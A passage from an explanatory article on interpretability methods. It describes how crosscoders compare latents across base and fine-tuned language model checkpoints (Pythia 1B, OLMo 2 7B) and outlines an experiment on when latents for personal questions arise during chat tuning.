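Shi and colleagues also ran a version of the last test, for mathematics rather than personas. They saved each model five times during tuning and trained a crosscoder on each saved version paired with the base model. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, many exclusive latents appeared early and stayed. Reinforcement learning produced fewer, and the most exclusive ones kept changing until near the end of tuning.

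Chat tuning usually begins with supervised examples, so one might expect its new latents to appear in that stage. The comparison is only suggestive, because Shi and colleagues used the L1 penalty, which can make shared latents look exclusive. They also point out that latents with the same number in two separately trained crosscoders need not correspond, which makes it hard to track a latent from one crosscoder to the other.

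A joint crosscoder for several versions avoids the matching problem. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained such crosscoders on sets of three checkpoints from the pre-training of small models. They wanted to know when latents begin to matter for grammar, so they estimated how much removing each latent would change the model's preference for the correct word. If $E_j^{c}$ is that effect for latent $j$ at checkpoint $c$, its share is

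$$r_j^{c} = \frac{\lvert E_j^{c}\rvert}{\sum_{c'}\lvert E_j^{c'}\rvert}$$

In Pythia 1B, a latent for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. Its effect on grammar therefore developed late. A latent for the word "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34 at the same points, so it mattered early and again at the end.

The same method could compare a base model with the versions after supervised fine-tuning and after the rest of chat tuning. Suppose the personal-question latent had shares of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 in these three models. Tuning would then have given the latent its effect on replies, but the base model could already have had the direction, because the share would also be 0 if the base model represented the concept without using it for this purpose. Researchers would need to measure the direction's presence as well as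 its effect.

OLMo 2 7B would suit this experiment because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of tuning. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) used these checkpoints to study how well a model keeps track of information in its prompt. A classifier that reads this information from the activations had an accuracy of 0.787 on the base model and 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, with little change after that. The base model failed to recall the information in 194 of 400 cases, compared with 58 after supervised fine-tuning and 48 by the end of tuning.

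The paper cautions that this doesn't establish whether supervised fine-tuning created the representation or made an existing one easier to read. An experiment on latents for personal questions would face the same ambiguity unless it also tested for them in the base checkpoint, using plain-text dialogues, interviews and fiction. The experiment would be most informative with a base model whose training text predates ChatGPT, since a newer one may have been trained on thousands of answers that chatbots gave to questions about their feelings.
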